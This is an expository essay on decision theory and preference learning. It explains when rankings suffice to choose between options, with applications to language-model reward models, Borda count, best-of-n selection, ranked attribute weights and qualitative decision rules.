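In decision theory, an act assigns a result to each state of the world. Leaving an umbrella at home results in a dry walk if the weather is dry and a soaking if it rains. A developer's choice of language model has the same structure, because a model assigns a response, or a lottery over responses, to each prompt. Whitfill and Slocum use this similarity to prove that a developer whose preferences satisfy the four axioms ranks models by a sum over prompts, in which each response's reward is weighted by the response's probability.

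Compared with taking the umbrella, leaving it gains 1 − u if the weather is dry and loses u if it rains. Leaving it is better when

(1 − r) × (1 − u) > r × u

Compared with Model 2, Model 1 gains some amount g on the medical question and loses some amount h on the toast. If a share s of requests are medical and the rest are for toasts, Model 1 is better when

s × g > (1 − s) × h

We can get r from a weather forecast and s from usage records. We know from the ranking that the gains and losses are positive, but the decision also depends on their ratio. Whitfill and Slocum give an example with three prompts. On one prompt, the first model corrects a dangerous medical error, an improvement worth 100. On each of the other two, the second model is better by 0.2. The second model wins two of the three comparisons, but its improvements are worth 0.4 in total.

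Whitfill and Slocum also show that if we know all of the developer's preferences between models, we know the reward function up to one positive multiplier shared by all prompts and a separate constant added for each prompt. The comparisons used in chatbot training don't determine these constants, but this doesn't affect the choice of model. Every model has to respond to every prompt, so a prompt's constant adds the same amount to every model's total. A separate multiplier for each prompt can affect the choice, because it changes how much an improvement on one prompt is worth relative to an improvement on another. Comparing responses to the same prompt doesn't determine these multipliers either, so Whitfill and Slocum asked people how much they would pay for each improvement.

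### How much Borda count can lose

An algorithm that sometimes picks the wrong option might still lose very little utility. Voting researchers measure the possible loss by distortion, which is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the option a method picks, in the worst case over all utilities that fit the available comparisons. A distortion of 1 means the method always does as well as possible, and a distortion of 2 means it may achieve only half the best achievable average utility.

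If an adviser knows only the walker's ranking and the chance of rain is 50 per cent, always leaving the umbrella has a distortion of 2. Leaving it yields an expected utility of 0.5, while taking it yields u, which could be almost 1. Always taking the umbrella has unlimited distortion, because u could also be arbitrarily close to zero, while leaving it would still yield 0.5.

The distortion of a fitted reward model depends on the ranking it produces. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to pooled comparisons ranks responses by Borda count. In this voting rule, each voter gives 0 points to their last choice, 1 to the next one up and so on, and the option with the most points wins.

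The proof assumes unlimited data and a separate score for each response. At the best fit, each response's predicted win rate against a randomly drawn alternative equals its actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the response's score, so responses with higher average win rates must have higher scores. If every pair appears equally often, a response's average win rate is its Borda total on a different scale.

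Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, give an example in which Borda count picks the wrong option. They treat a language model as having already learned several strategies for answering queries, so further training only decides which strategy it uses for each query. In their example, the model cannot tell three queries apart, so it has to use the same strategy for all of them. The utilities below are one set of numbers that meets their conditions.

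| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total utility | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 + 2 + 0 = 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 2 = 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

Borda count picks A, although C's total utility is 35 per cent higher. C never comes first, but it is nearly as good as the winner on every query.

This decision has the same structure as the umbrella decision. For a query drawn at random, A is a lottery with a two-thirds chance of the best outcome and a one-third chance of the worst, while C yields the middle outcome for certain. C is better when u is above 2/3, so a person with Ruth's utilities should choose C and a person with Jim's should choose A. Second place out of three earns half as many Borda points as first place, so Borda count gives the choice that would be right if u were 0.5.

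Borda count rejects the compromise here, although Halpern and colleagues describe it as a rule that favours broadly acceptable compromises over polarising options. It gives C credit for never coming last, which a count of first places would not, but too little when the middle outcome is nearly as good as the best. The error can be larger than in this example. If A comes first on 51 per cent of queries and B on the other 49 per cent, with C always second, Borda count picks A even though A's average utility is 0.51 and C's is still 0.9.

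Zhao and colleagues think that something similar happens when language models learn to reason. A model that often rechecks its work loses a little utility on easy problems but avoids serious errors on hard ones, so it resembles C. They selected 50 questions, each with two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without. They had the language model Gemini 2.0 Pro choose between the two answers as a human labeller might, and it chose the direct answer in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment supports only part of their argument, because the labeller was simulated and both answers were always correct. It suggests that comparisons penalise backtracking where it wasn't needed, but does not measure how much utility a model would lose as a result.

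### A loss that grows with the number of strategies

Other algorithms could handle the three queries better than Borda count, but none can avoid large losses in every case. Zhao and colleagues prove this in Theorem 3.3, which covers any pretrained model with m strategies and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For each such pair, there is a utility function under which the best model that training could have produced has at least c√m times the expected utility of the model the algorithm returns, where c is a constant.

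Suppose a model has 100 strategies and cannot tell its queries apart, and the queries fall into ten equal groups. Strategy 1 ranks first for queries in group 1, strategy 2 ranks first for queries in group 2, and so on up to group 10. For every query, the remaining strategies follow in the same fixed order. The algorithm receives all of these rankings and chooses a strategy, perhaps at random. However it chooses, at least one of the first ten strategies, say strategy 7, has no more than a 10 per cent chance of being chosen.

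Now suppose that group 7 is the only group for which the choice matters. On its queries, strategy 7 is worth almost 1 and every other strategy almost nothing. On all other queries, every strategy is worth about 0.01, with tiny differences that keep the rankings as they were. Always using strategy 7 yields

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109

The algorithm uses strategy 7 at most a tenth of the time, so it gets no more than

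0.1 × 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.019

The ratio is about 5.7. With m strategies and √m groups, the same calculation gives a ratio of roughly √m / 2, or about 50 for 10,000 strategies.

The full theorem also covers models that can distinguish some queries and use different strategies for them. Zhao and colleagues show that we can always form the groups so that, however the model sorts its queries, each group is spread over the model's categories in much the same way. This requires far more queries than strategies or categories. Their general bound is, up to a constant, the smaller of √m and

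Q / (√(Q × (log Φ + Z)) + Z)

where Q is the number of queries, Z is the number of categories and Φ is the number of ways in which the model could learn to sort queries into them. When Z is close to Q, the second expression is small and the bound says little, as we would expect of a model that could learn the best strategy for nearly every query separately.

The theorem's other assumptions favor the algorithm. It can request any comparison, with no limit on the number and no errors in the answers, and it has unlimited computing power. The utilities are between 0 and 1 and add up to 1 across the strategies for each query, which rules out the trivial case where some queries matter more than others in total. But the algorithm learns only the order of the strategies on each query. Zhao and colleagues point out that a few numerical answers would remove most of the loss.

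Researchers had already found the same growth with √m in elections, where the average is over voters instead of queries. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, attribute this growth to ballots not recording the intensity of preferences, since a ballot looks the same whether the voter strongly prefers one candidate or is breaking a tie.

### Why the worst case is not the typical loss

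The example with 100 strategies depends on an unusual pattern of utilities. Nine tenths of the queries have almost nothing at stake, and only one strategy works on the rest. If we keep the same rankings but make every query's first choice worth 1 and everything else worth almost nothing, each of the first ten strategies yields about 0.1, so an algorithm that picks any of them loses almost nothing. The theorem guarantees that a harmful pattern exists for every algorithm, but it doesn't estimate how often real utilities resemble it.

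In the example with three queries, we can calculate an average loss if we assume a distribution for u. Suppose C has the same utility u on all three queries, and every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Picking A always yields a total of 2. Someone who knew u would pick C whenever 3u exceeded 2, and their total would average 2.17. Knowing the strength of preference would therefore raise the total by about 8 per cent on average, compared with 50 per cent in the worst case, where u is almost 1. A different assumption about u would give a different average, and we can't determine from the comparisons which assumption to make.

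Distortion also depends on where we put zero. Adding 1 to all of the walker's utilities changes none of their choices, but it reduces the distortion of leaving the umbrella from 2 to 1.33, and the distortion of taking it from unlimited to 1.5. A large ratio can therefore mean that the utility of the method's result is close to the chosen zero, even if the difference in utility is modest. The maximum regret is 0.5 for either choice, wherever we put zero.

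Finally, people's answers are not free of noise, and noise can carry information about strength of preference. Gölz and colleagues assume that each person chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model in which the log-odds are β times the difference in utility, with utilities between 0 and 1. If each person answers only one question, every method has a distortion of at least

(β / 2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

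on some population. With β = 5, a person picks an outcome worth 1 over an outcome worth 0 about 99.3 per cent of the time, and this limit is about 2.5. A voting rule called maximal lotteries, which picks options at random with carefully chosen probabilities, comes close to the limit however many options there are. Borda count can do about twice as badly when β is large. As β grows, answers become more consistent and the limit rises without end, because perfectly consistent answers contain only the order. These milder limits require the noise to follow the assumed formula, and Zhao and colleagues show that with another natural form of noise the loss can still grow with the number of strategies.

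## Decisions for which a ranking is enough

A ranking is enough for any choice among outcomes that are certain, and for a developer who can choose the response to each prompt separately. It also settles some choices between lotteries, and can nearly settle others if we add an assumption about the utilities.

### The best of several answers

In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt, a reward model scores them, and the user receives the answer with the highest score. Doubling or cubing all the scores wouldn't change which answer the user receives. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) conclude that a reward model used this way only has to be order-consistent, meaning that it gives the higher score to whichever answer has the higher true reward. It doesn't have to predict how often people prefer one answer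 to another. The paper therefore proposes replacing the Bradley–Terry fit with an ordinary classifier, which takes one answer at a time and estimates whether it won its comparison.

*Whether or Where?* (2026) derives the average true reward of the selected answer. Let t be the share of possible answers that would score lower than a given answer, and let Q(t) be the average true reward of answers at that point in the ranking. An answer at t wins if the other n − 1 all score lower, which has probability t^(n − 1), and any of the n answers could be the winner. The average true reward is therefore

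∫ Q(t) × n × t^(n − 1) dt, from t = 0 to t = 1

This formula uses only the ranking of the scores. As n grows, the weight n × t^(n − 1) concentrates near t = 1, so the result depends more and more on the answers at the top of the reward model's ranking. If the order is wrong there, sampling more answers can lower the average true reward. Suppose that Q(t) = t for the lower 95 per cent of answers, but that the top 5 per cent are worthless answers that the reward model wrongly ranks highest. The average true reward is then 0.45 with one answer and 0.62 with four, but falls to 0.39 with 16 and 0.04 with 64.

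Misordering nearly equal answers matters much less, and noisy comparisons mostly produce errors of this kind. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses a ranking built by comparing every pair of answers once and sorting by win rate. It assumes that people follow the Bradley–Terry model and that true rewards are normally distributed. With 100 answers, every win rate is very likely to be within 31 percentage points of its expected value, and with 1,000 answers, within 12. The top-ranked answer therefore has a true reward close to the highest available, even if another answer is better. These bounds are loose, and ranking 1,000 answers to one prompt this way would require nearly half a million comparisons.

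Sun and colleagues also prove that a model that matches enough of people's labels must get most of the true order right, but the conditions are demanding. In one version, the model has to match 99.75 per cent of the labels, and for nearly every pair, people have to choose the correct label at least 97 per cent of the time. Even then, the theorem only guarantees the right order for about 75 per cent of pairs. In their illustration, with normally distributed rewards, people label between 67 and 84 per cent of pairs correctly, depending on their skill and on how much the answers differ. No model could match 99.75 per cent of labels that noisy. The argument that order is enough for best-of-n selection is sound, but this theorem does little to show that a reward model has learned the order.

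### Why this doesn't contradict the impossibility theorems

Whitfill and Slocum's theorem depends on a trade-off between prompts, such as the medical question and the wedding toast. Best-of-n selection avoids this trade-off by handling each prompt separately as it arrives. If the samples for each prompt include the better answer, the user gets it, and nobody has to decide how much a better medical answer is worth relative to a better toast. A developer who trains one network to answer every prompt faces the trade-off again.

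The strength of preference can matter even with a single prompt. Developers who train a model by reinforcement learning commonly subtract a penalty from the score for moving away from the original model. The model that maximises the penalised score gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(score/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses that start out equally likely, and τ is 1. The trained model gives the better response 73 per cent of the time if their scores differ by 1 and 95 per cent of the time if they differ by 3, even though the ranking is the same in both cases.

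Sun and colleagues' condition is stronger than best-of-n selection requires, since it also covers the order of responses to different prompts. That extra information can settle a trade-off. Suppose people rank the better medical answer first, followed by the better toast, the worse toast, and the worse medical answer. If a single scale underlies both these judgements and the developer's trade-offs, the gap between the medical answers contains the gap between the toasts, so it must be larger. A developer who expects both prompts equally often should then choose Model 1. But if the worse medical answer ranked third and the worse toast last, the two gaps would only overlap, and either could be larger.

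### Lotteries that every increasing utility function ranks the same way

When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking of the outcomes can still be enough to choose between two lotteries if one stochastically dominates the other. Lottery L stochastically dominates lottery M if, for every outcome in the ranking, L has at least as high a chance as M of yielding that outcome or a better one. L's expected utility is then at least as high as M's for every utility function that agrees with the ranking.

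To prove this, number the outcomes from 1 (worst) to n (best), with utilities u₁ to uₙ, and let S(k) be a lottery's chance of yielding outcome k or better. We can picture each utility as the height of a step on a staircase. Everyone gets at least u₁, and the rise from step k − 1 to step k counts only if the lottery yields outcome k or better. The expected utility is therefore

u₁ + (u₂ − u₁) × S(2) + (u₃ − u₂) × S(3) + … + (uₙ − uₙ₋₁) × S(n)

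The utilities follow the ranking, so no rise is negative. If S(k) is at least as large for L as for M at every k, then each term is at least as large for L, and so is the total.

The converse is also true. If M has a higher chance than L of reaching some outcome k or better, we can choose a utility function that rises almost entirely at k and only slightly elsewhere, and M will have the higher expected utility. So all increasing utility functions agree that L is at least as good as M exactly when L dominates M.

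Three lotteries, L, M and K, have the same four possible outcomes. Listed from the worst outcome to the best, the probabilities are (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) for L, (0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3) for M and (0, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2) for K.

| Chance of reaching at least | L | M | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| the second-worst outcome | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| the second-best outcome | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| the best outcome | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

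L dominates M. Its chances are higher by 0.1 in every row, so if the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, its expected utility is higher by exactly 0.1, whatever the middle outcomes are worth. (L is M with a 10 per cent chance moved from the worst outcome to the best.)

L and K are different. L has a better chance of the top two outcomes, but K rules out the worst one, so neither dominates. If a is the utility of the second-worst outcome, L's advantage over K is

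−0.1 × a + 0.2 × (1 − a) = 0.2 − 0.3 × a

L is better if a is below 2/3, and K is better if a is above it. The ranking alone can't decide between them, but we only need to know whether a is above or below 2/3. The utility of the second-best outcome doesn't matter.

In the umbrella decision, neither option dominates the other unless the forecast is certain. Leaving the umbrella behind gives a better chance of the best outcome but also a greater chance of the worst. The same conflict arises whenever someone compares a middle-ranked outcome with a lottery that might turn out better or worse.

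Dominance justifies sampling more answers in best-of-n selection if the reward model ranks them correctly. If one answer in ten is excellent, the best of four is excellent 34 per cent of the time and the best of 16 is 81 per cent of the time. The same argument works at every level of quality, so the best of 16 dominates the best of four. Once each sample costs money, however, the developer has to decide whether the improvement is worth the price, which requires more than a ranking of answers.

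### How often dominance applies

With two outcomes, the lottery with the better chance of the preferred outcome always dominates. With more outcomes, dominance becomes less common. If we draw two lotteries independently, by a method that treats all n outcomes alike and practically never produces ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 2/n.

To see why, we can subtract the second lottery's probability from the first's for each outcome, then add up the differences from the worst outcome to the best. The running total ends at zero because each lottery's probabilities add up to 1. If the total never rises above zero, the first lottery dominates, because its chance of an outcome at or below any given level is no higher than the second's. If the total never falls below zero, the second lottery dominates.

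Now write the differences around a circle and start adding from different places. Take the differences 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2:

| Starting from | Running totals | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1, −0.2, 0 | Neither dominates |
| −0.3 | −0.3, −0.1, 0 | The first lottery dominates |
| 0.2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0 | The second lottery dominates |

Whatever the differences, the running total has one highest and one lowest point on its way around the circle. If we start just after the highest point, the total never rises above its starting value, and just after the lowest, it never falls below. Every other starting place has both a higher and a lower point ahead of it, so exactly two of the n starting places produce dominance. Because the drawing method treats the outcomes alike, all n starting places are equally likely, so the probability of dominance is 2/n.

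A ranking settles the choice between two unrelated lotteries in 67 per cent of cases with three outcomes, 50 per cent with four, 20 per cent with ten and 2 per cent with 100. A long, finely graded ranking will therefore rarely be enough for such a choice.

Real options are not random draws, though. A medical treatment that shifts every patient's chances towards better health dominates leaving them untreated, however many grades of health we distinguish. But people tend to discard obviously worse options before they ask for advice, which leaves them with the difficult pairs. The figure of 2/n is more useful as a warning about long rankings than as a forecast for any particular decision.

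### A ranking with a prior

When neither lottery dominates, we can still choose if we have a prior over the utilities that fit the ranking. A lottery's expected utility is a sum of utilities weighted by fixed probabilities, so its average over the prior depends only on the mean utility of each outcome. We can therefore maximize average expected utility by replacing each unknown utility with its mean and ignoring the rest of the prior.

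The simplest prior makes all utilities that fit the ranking equally likely, with the worst option at 0 and the best at 1. The mean utilities are then equally spaced. Sarabando and Dias, in *Simple procedures of choice in multicriteria problems without precise information*, show this geometrically for five options. The possible utilities form a tetrahedron. At each of its four corners, every option above some point in the ranking is worth 1 and every option below it is worth 0. The centre of the tetrahedron is the average of its corners, so the mean utilities are 1, 3/4, 1/2, 1/4 and 0.

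For three outcomes, this means treating u as 1/2, as Borda count does. Borda count is therefore the best rule on average under this prior, even though it can lose a lot in the worst case.

Suppose someone can have the middle outcome for certain, or a lottery with a 30 per cent chance of the best outcome and otherwise the worst. In the umbrella decision, this is a day with a 70 per cent chance of rain. The mean of u is 0.5, which is more than 0.3, so they should take the middle outcome. This is a mistake if u is actually below 0.3, and it then costs 0.3 − u. The expected loss from not knowing u is the area of a triangle with both sides equal to 0.3:

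0.3² / 2 = 0.045

Someone who knew u would average 0.545 instead of 0.5. The average loss from not knowing u is at most 0.125, which occurs when the lottery has a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome. For L and K, equally spaced utilities give the second-worst outcome a utility of 1/3, which makes L better by 0.1. Under the uniform prior, L is the right choice with probability 8/9, and the expected loss from choosing it is about 0.004.

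These small losses depend on the prior, which doesn't come from the ranking. If low values of u are instead more likely, with a density that falls steadily from 2 at u = 0 to zero at u = 1, the mean is 1/3. The middle outcome is still a better choice than a 30 per cent lottery, but the expected loss rises to 0.081. A prior with a mean below 0.3 would reverse the choice. A particular person's loss can also exceed the expected loss. Jim, whose u is 0.2, loses 0.1 by taking the middle outcome here, whatever prior his adviser used.

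### Ranked weights

To help people choose between options with several attributes, such as flats that differ in rent, size and location, analysts usually score each option from 0 to 1 on each attribute, multiply the scores by weights that add up to 1, and choose the option with the highest total. People often find it hard to state the weights but can rank them.

Rank-order centroid weights are the average of all the weights that fit such a ranking, under a uniform prior. With n attributes, the weight of the attribute in place i is

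(1/n) × (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n)

For three attributes, the weights are 0.61, 0.28 and 0.11. Ranked utilities are equally spaced under a uniform prior, but these weights are not, because they have to add up to 1, while utilities only have to stay between 0 and 1.

In *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* (1996), Barron and Barrett used simulations to compare centroid weights with other formulas. Until then, many analysts thought equal weights worked well enough that further questions about weights were unnecessary, according to Danielson's *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA* (2023). Such a simulation generates random scores and random "true" weights, finds the best option, and checks whether a formula that uses only the ranking of the weights picks the same one. The hit rate is the percentage of matches. Barron and Barrett also measured how much value was lost when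 a formula picked a different option. They found that all three rank-based formulas they evaluated worked surprisingly well, and that centroid weights were the most accurate.

In later simulations with the same design, Sarabando and Dias used 5 to 15 attributes and 5 to 15 options, and centroid weights found the best option 80 to 88 per cent of the time. They then tried the reverse problem, in which the analyst knows the weights but has only a ranking of the options on each attribute. Equally spaced scores found the best option 77 to 81 per cent of the time, and the average loss over all problems was between 0.005 and 0.014 on a scale from 0 to 1. When both the weights and the scores came from rankings, the best option was found only 71 to 76 per cent of the time, but a shortlist of two contained it at least 89 per cent of the time.

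People can also rank the gaps between neighbouring options, which gives information between ordinal and cardinal. Suppose a person has ranked four options and says the bottom gap is the largest, the top gap the next largest and the middle gap the smallest. The three gaps add up to 1, as weights do, so the centroid formula applies to them and gives 11/18, 5/18 and 2/18, in that order. The scores, from worst to best option, are then 0, 0.61, 0.72 and 1. With known weights, these few extra ordinal answers raised the hit rate in Sarabando and Dias's simulations substantially, to between 91 and 93 per cent.

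### What the simulations assume

Which formula performs best in a simulation depends heavily on how the simulation generates the true weights. Sarabando and Dias (2009), in *Multiattribute Choice With Ordinal Information*, defend the uniform distribution, arguing that a complete ranking gives no reason to consider any of the weights consistent with it likelier than others. However, a uniform distribution over weights can be defined in more than one way.

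*Efficient Weight Ranking in Multi-Criteria Decision Support Systems* (Lakmayer and Danielson, 2025) describes two ways of assigning weights. A person can divide 100 points among the attributes, or rate each attribute separately and have the analyst divide each rating by the total. If all divisions of the points are equally likely, the average weights are the centroid weights. If all ratings are equally likely, the average weights are much more even. For three attributes, they are close to 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17, which are in proportion to 3, 2 and 1.

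Danielson and Ekenberg (2017) ran both kinds of simulation in *Trade-Offs for Ordinal Ranking Methods in Multi-criteria Decisions*. The rank-exponent formula in the table raises the numbers 3, 2 and 1 (or the equivalent for more attributes) to a power, then divides each result by the sum of the results.

| Attributes and options | How the simulation generates true weights | Centroid | Rank exponent | Equal weights |
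|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | Dividing points | 90.2% | 88.9% | 72.9% |
| 3 and 3 | Separate ratings | 87.3% | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| 12 and 12 | Dividing points | 83.4% | 74.2% | 45.7% |
| 12 and 12 | Separate ratings | 73.4% | 87.4% | 58.7% |

The centroid formula beats the other rank-based formula when the true weights come from the prior whose average it is, and loses to it otherwise. This is predictable from the linearity of expected utility, so the simulations give little reason to prefer one prior to the other. They give stronger evidence that a ranking is useful under either prior, since both rank-based formulas beat equal weights by a wide margin in every row.

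Real weights seem to be more equal than the centroid formula implies. *An Empirical Comparison of Rank-Based Surrogate Weights in Additive Multiattribute Decision Analysis* (2023) compares eight formulas with a large sample of weights that people gave in real decisions. Centroid weights were relatively far from the real ones. The closest on average was a compromise between two older formulas, which gives 0.52, 0.30 and 0.17 for three attributes. Making each weight 0.716 times the one before did about as well on three of the four measures, and gives 0.45, 0.32 and 0.23. Because the weights came from people instead of a random number generator, this evidence should count for more than the simulations when choosing a formula. However, it measures the distance between weights, and a formula whose weights are somewhat off can still lead to the right flat.

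Some researchers have also objected that uniformly random weights look unnatural. Lakmayer and Danielson describe one remedy, which is to discard any set of weights in which the largest exceeds the second largest by more than 0.2. This rule would also discard the centroid weights for three attributes, where that gap is 0.33.

Asking for a ranking is not always best, even when people's judgements contain errors. *Attribute weighting methods and decision quality in the presence of response error* reports that, in simulations with random errors, weights based on judged ratios, such as "rent matters twice as much as size", led to better decisions than weights based on rankings in some conditions.

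### Comparing lotteries and bundles

No prior is needed if the person can rank more complex options than single outcomes, such as lotteries. A choice between two lotteries is an ordinal answer, but it restricts the utilities because the preferred lottery must have the higher expected utility. For example, if someone prefers L to K, the second-worst outcome must have a utility below 2/3. Enough of these answers determine every utility, as in the search for u with lottery tickets.

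Choices between bundles can do something similar without any chance events. Suppose someone values a job by adding up its advantages, so that each extra day of holiday is worth the same amount of extra pay. They prefer two more days of holiday to another £200 a month, but prefer another £300 a month to the two days. Each day is then worth between £100 and £150 a month to them. Further questions could narrow the range, and the same method would give the value of a shorter commute. The method only works if values add up. If the tenth extra day of holiday is worth less than the first, a single value per day will be inaccurate for large changes.

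These trade-offs show how a person weighs pay against holidays, but not how they feel about risk. Let V be the total value of a job's advantages, in pounds a month. A person with utility V and a person with utility √V would agree about every pair of certain jobs, because the square root of a larger number is larger. No number of questions about pay and holidays could therefore distinguish them. But they would disagree if offered a choice between a job with advantages worth £400 and an even chance of jobs with advantages worth £1,000 and nothing. The first person would take the gamble, which has an expected utility of 500, against 400 for the certain job. The second would take the certain job, which has a utility of 20, against 15.8 for the gamble.

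Sarabando and Dias make this distinction, noting that a utility function, unlike an ordinary value function, can also represent different attitudes towards risk. Knowing the trade-offs still helps a great deal. Once we can work out V for any job, we only need to find one curve that turns V into utility, instead of a separate utility for every possible job.

The same gap can appear in the umbrella example if someone judges several days together by adding up the value of each. Suppose they prefer two middle days to one best and one worst day, so that a walk with the umbrella has a value above 0.5, say 0.6. If they like risk, and their utility is the square of the total value, they should leave the umbrella on a single day with a 50 per cent chance of rain, even though taking it has a higher expected value (0.6 against 0.5). Taking it has a utility of only 0.36, while leaving it has an expected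 utility of 0.5.

Engineers who learn a reward function from comparisons of trajectories, and then train a system to maximise its average return, assume that the total reward is also the person's utility under risk. This may be reasonable for a robot that repeats a small task thousands of times, because good and bad luck largely cancel out. It is harder to justify for a single high-stakes decision. Only choices that involve risk can show whether the assumption is right.

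## Decision rules that use only order

When a ranking is not enough to compare expected utilities, one option is to replace expected utility with a rule that uses only the ranking and takes no averages. Nobody then has to say how much better one outcome is than another.

### Preferring the act that does better more often

The lifting rule ranks one act above another if the states of the world where it gives a better result are together more likely than the states where it gives a worse one. States where the two acts do equally well don't affect the ranking.

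In the umbrella decision, taking the umbrella is better if it rains and leaving it is better if it stays dry, so the lifting rule recommends the umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not, whatever u is. That suits someone whose u is 0.5. But if the chance of rain is 40 per cent, Ruth, whose u is 0.9, would follow the rule by leaving the umbrella and get an expected utility of 0.6, instead of the 0.9 she would get by taking it.

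The rule can fail more seriously with three acts. Suppose three states are equally likely and the numbers are ranks, with higher numbers for better outcomes.

| Act | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| G | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 2 |

F does better than G in states 1 and 2, G does better than H in states 1 and 3, and H does better than F in states 2 and 3. The rule therefore prefers F to G, G to H and H to F, because the preferred act in each pair does better with probability two thirds. Yet all three acts are the same lottery, with a one-third chance of each outcome, so every utility function assigns them the same expected utility.

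Dubois, Fargier and Prade (1997), in *Decision-Making under Ordinal Preferences and Comparative Uncertainty*, give a six-state example in which the rule's preferences form a cycle among very different acts. If we read their numbers as amounts of money, one act averages 8.9 and another −1.1, but the rule prefers the second because it does better with probability 5/9.

### What the axioms leave

Dubois and colleagues then ask which ways of judging likelihood would stop the lifting rule from producing cycles. They start from the axioms that the statistician Leonard Savage used in 1954 to derive expected utility, and adapt them:

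- Preferences between acts are complete, and strict preference is transitive. (Savage also required indifference to be transitive.)
- If two acts have the same results outside some event, those shared results don't affect which act the person prefers. Savage called this the sure-thing principle.
- If one outcome is better than another, it is also better to get it in any particular event that the person doesn't dismiss as impossible.
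- Which of two events a person would rather bet on doesn't depend on the prizes.
- At least three outcomes differ in rank.

They add the lifting rule itself to these axioms. Together, the axioms have a drastic consequence, though each looks mild. Suppose there are three kinds of weather, and the person thinks sun is more likely than cloud and more likely than rain.

| Act | Sun | Cloud | Rain |
|---|---|---|---|
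| X | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Z | 1 | 2 | 3 |

X and Y differ only in sun, where X is better, and cloud, where Y is better. Sun is more likely, so the rule ranks X above Y. It ranks Y above Z in the same way, because sun is more likely than rain. Transitivity then requires X to rank above Z. But X is better than Z only in sun, so sun must be more likely than cloud and rain together.

Ordinary probabilities such as 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 don't meet this requirement. Probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 do, because each state is more probable than all the less likely ones combined. Few real forecasts are so lopsided.

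Possibility theory, an alternative to probability, meets the requirement by design. It ranks states by plausibility and treats an event as exactly as plausible as its most plausible state, so an event made up of many moderately plausible states is still only moderately plausible. Dubois and colleagues prove that, with two further conditions, the axioms lead to a rule of this kind. To compare two acts, the person looks at the most plausible states in which they differ. If one act does better in all of these states, the person prefers it, and if each act does better in some of them, the person is indifferent.

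This makes the rule either very risky or mostly indecisive. If no two states are equally plausible, each comparison depends on a single state, and the rule ignores even a disaster in the next most plausible one. If many states are equally plausible, most comparisons are ties. An act that does better in 99 of 100 equally plausible states ties with one that does better in the hundredth. Without the last of the further conditions, the person may have several plausibility rankings at once and prefer an act only when all of them agree, which makes the rule even less decisive.

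Savage's omelette shows both problems. A cook making a five-egg omelette has a sixth egg, which may be rotten. The numbers are again ranks.

| Act | Fresh egg | Rotten egg |
|---|---|---|
| Break it into the omelette | 6 (six-egg omelette) | 1 (nothing to eat) |
| Break it into a cup first | 5 (six-egg omelette, cup to wash) | 3 (five-egg omelette, cup to wash) |
| Throw it away | 2 (five-egg omelette, good egg wasted) | 4 (five-egg omelette) |

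A cook following this rule breaks the egg straight into the omelette if they think it is even slightly more likely to be fresh than rotten, and throws it away if they think rotten is more likely. If they think neither is more likely, all three acts tie. Breaking the egg into a cup first is never the single best act, although most cooks with serious doubts would do that.

An expected-utility maximiser could easily choose the cup. Suppose the six outcomes, from best to worst, have utilities 1, 0.95, 0.8, 0.75, 0.7 and 0. The cup is then the best choice whenever the chance of a fresh egg is between about 17 and 94 per cent. The ranking does not show how much worse it is to lose the whole omelette than to wash a cup.

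### States as voters

The cycle among F, G and H has the same form as a voting cycle. Each state acts like a voter who ranks the acts by their results in that state, and the lifting rule is a majority vote in which more probable states have more votes. Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem covers voting methods that rank three or more options using only voters' rankings. If such a method respects unanimous preferences, compares each pair without regard to the other options, and always produces a complete and transitive ranking, then the strict preferences of one voter, called a dictator, always prevail.

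Fargier and Perny (1999), in *Qualitative Models for Decision Under Uncertainty without the Commensurability Assumption*, apply this reasoning to decisions. They derive the lifting rule from a property they call qualitative independence, which means that a preference between two acts depends only on which act does better in each state. They show that, given a few of Savage's milder conditions, every rule with this property is a lifting rule, even if a person leaves some acts unranked.

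They then add transitivity of strict preference and find that one set of states must form an oligarchy. If an act does better in every state in that set, the person prefers it, whatever happens elsewhere. If each act does better in some state in the set, the person has no strict preference. For someone who thinks no state likelier than any other, the oligarchy must include every possible state, so they strictly prefer an act only when the other does better in no possible state. If preferences are also complete and indifference is transitive, the oligarchy shrinks to one dictator state, and the next most plausible state matters only when the two acts tie in the first. Such a person can't regard any two possible states as equally plausible.

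Fargier and Perny tried several solutions. Requiring only that preferences contain no cycles still gives some state an absolute veto. Dropping qualitative independence helps more, because a rule can then compare how likely each act is to reach each level of the ranking. This version of stochastic dominance uses comparative likelihoods instead of probabilities. It is transitive but leaves many pairs of acts unranked.

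### A common scale for likelihood and preference

Dubois and colleagues prefer a different reply, which is to put plausibility and utility on one scale from 0 to 1. The most plausible state has plausibility 1. A pessimistic person then values an act by

the smallest value, over all states, of max(1 − plausibility of the state, utility of the result)

This is the act's worst result, except that a bad result counts for less if its state is implausible. An optimistic person uses

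the largest value, over all states, of min(plausibility of the state, utility of the result)

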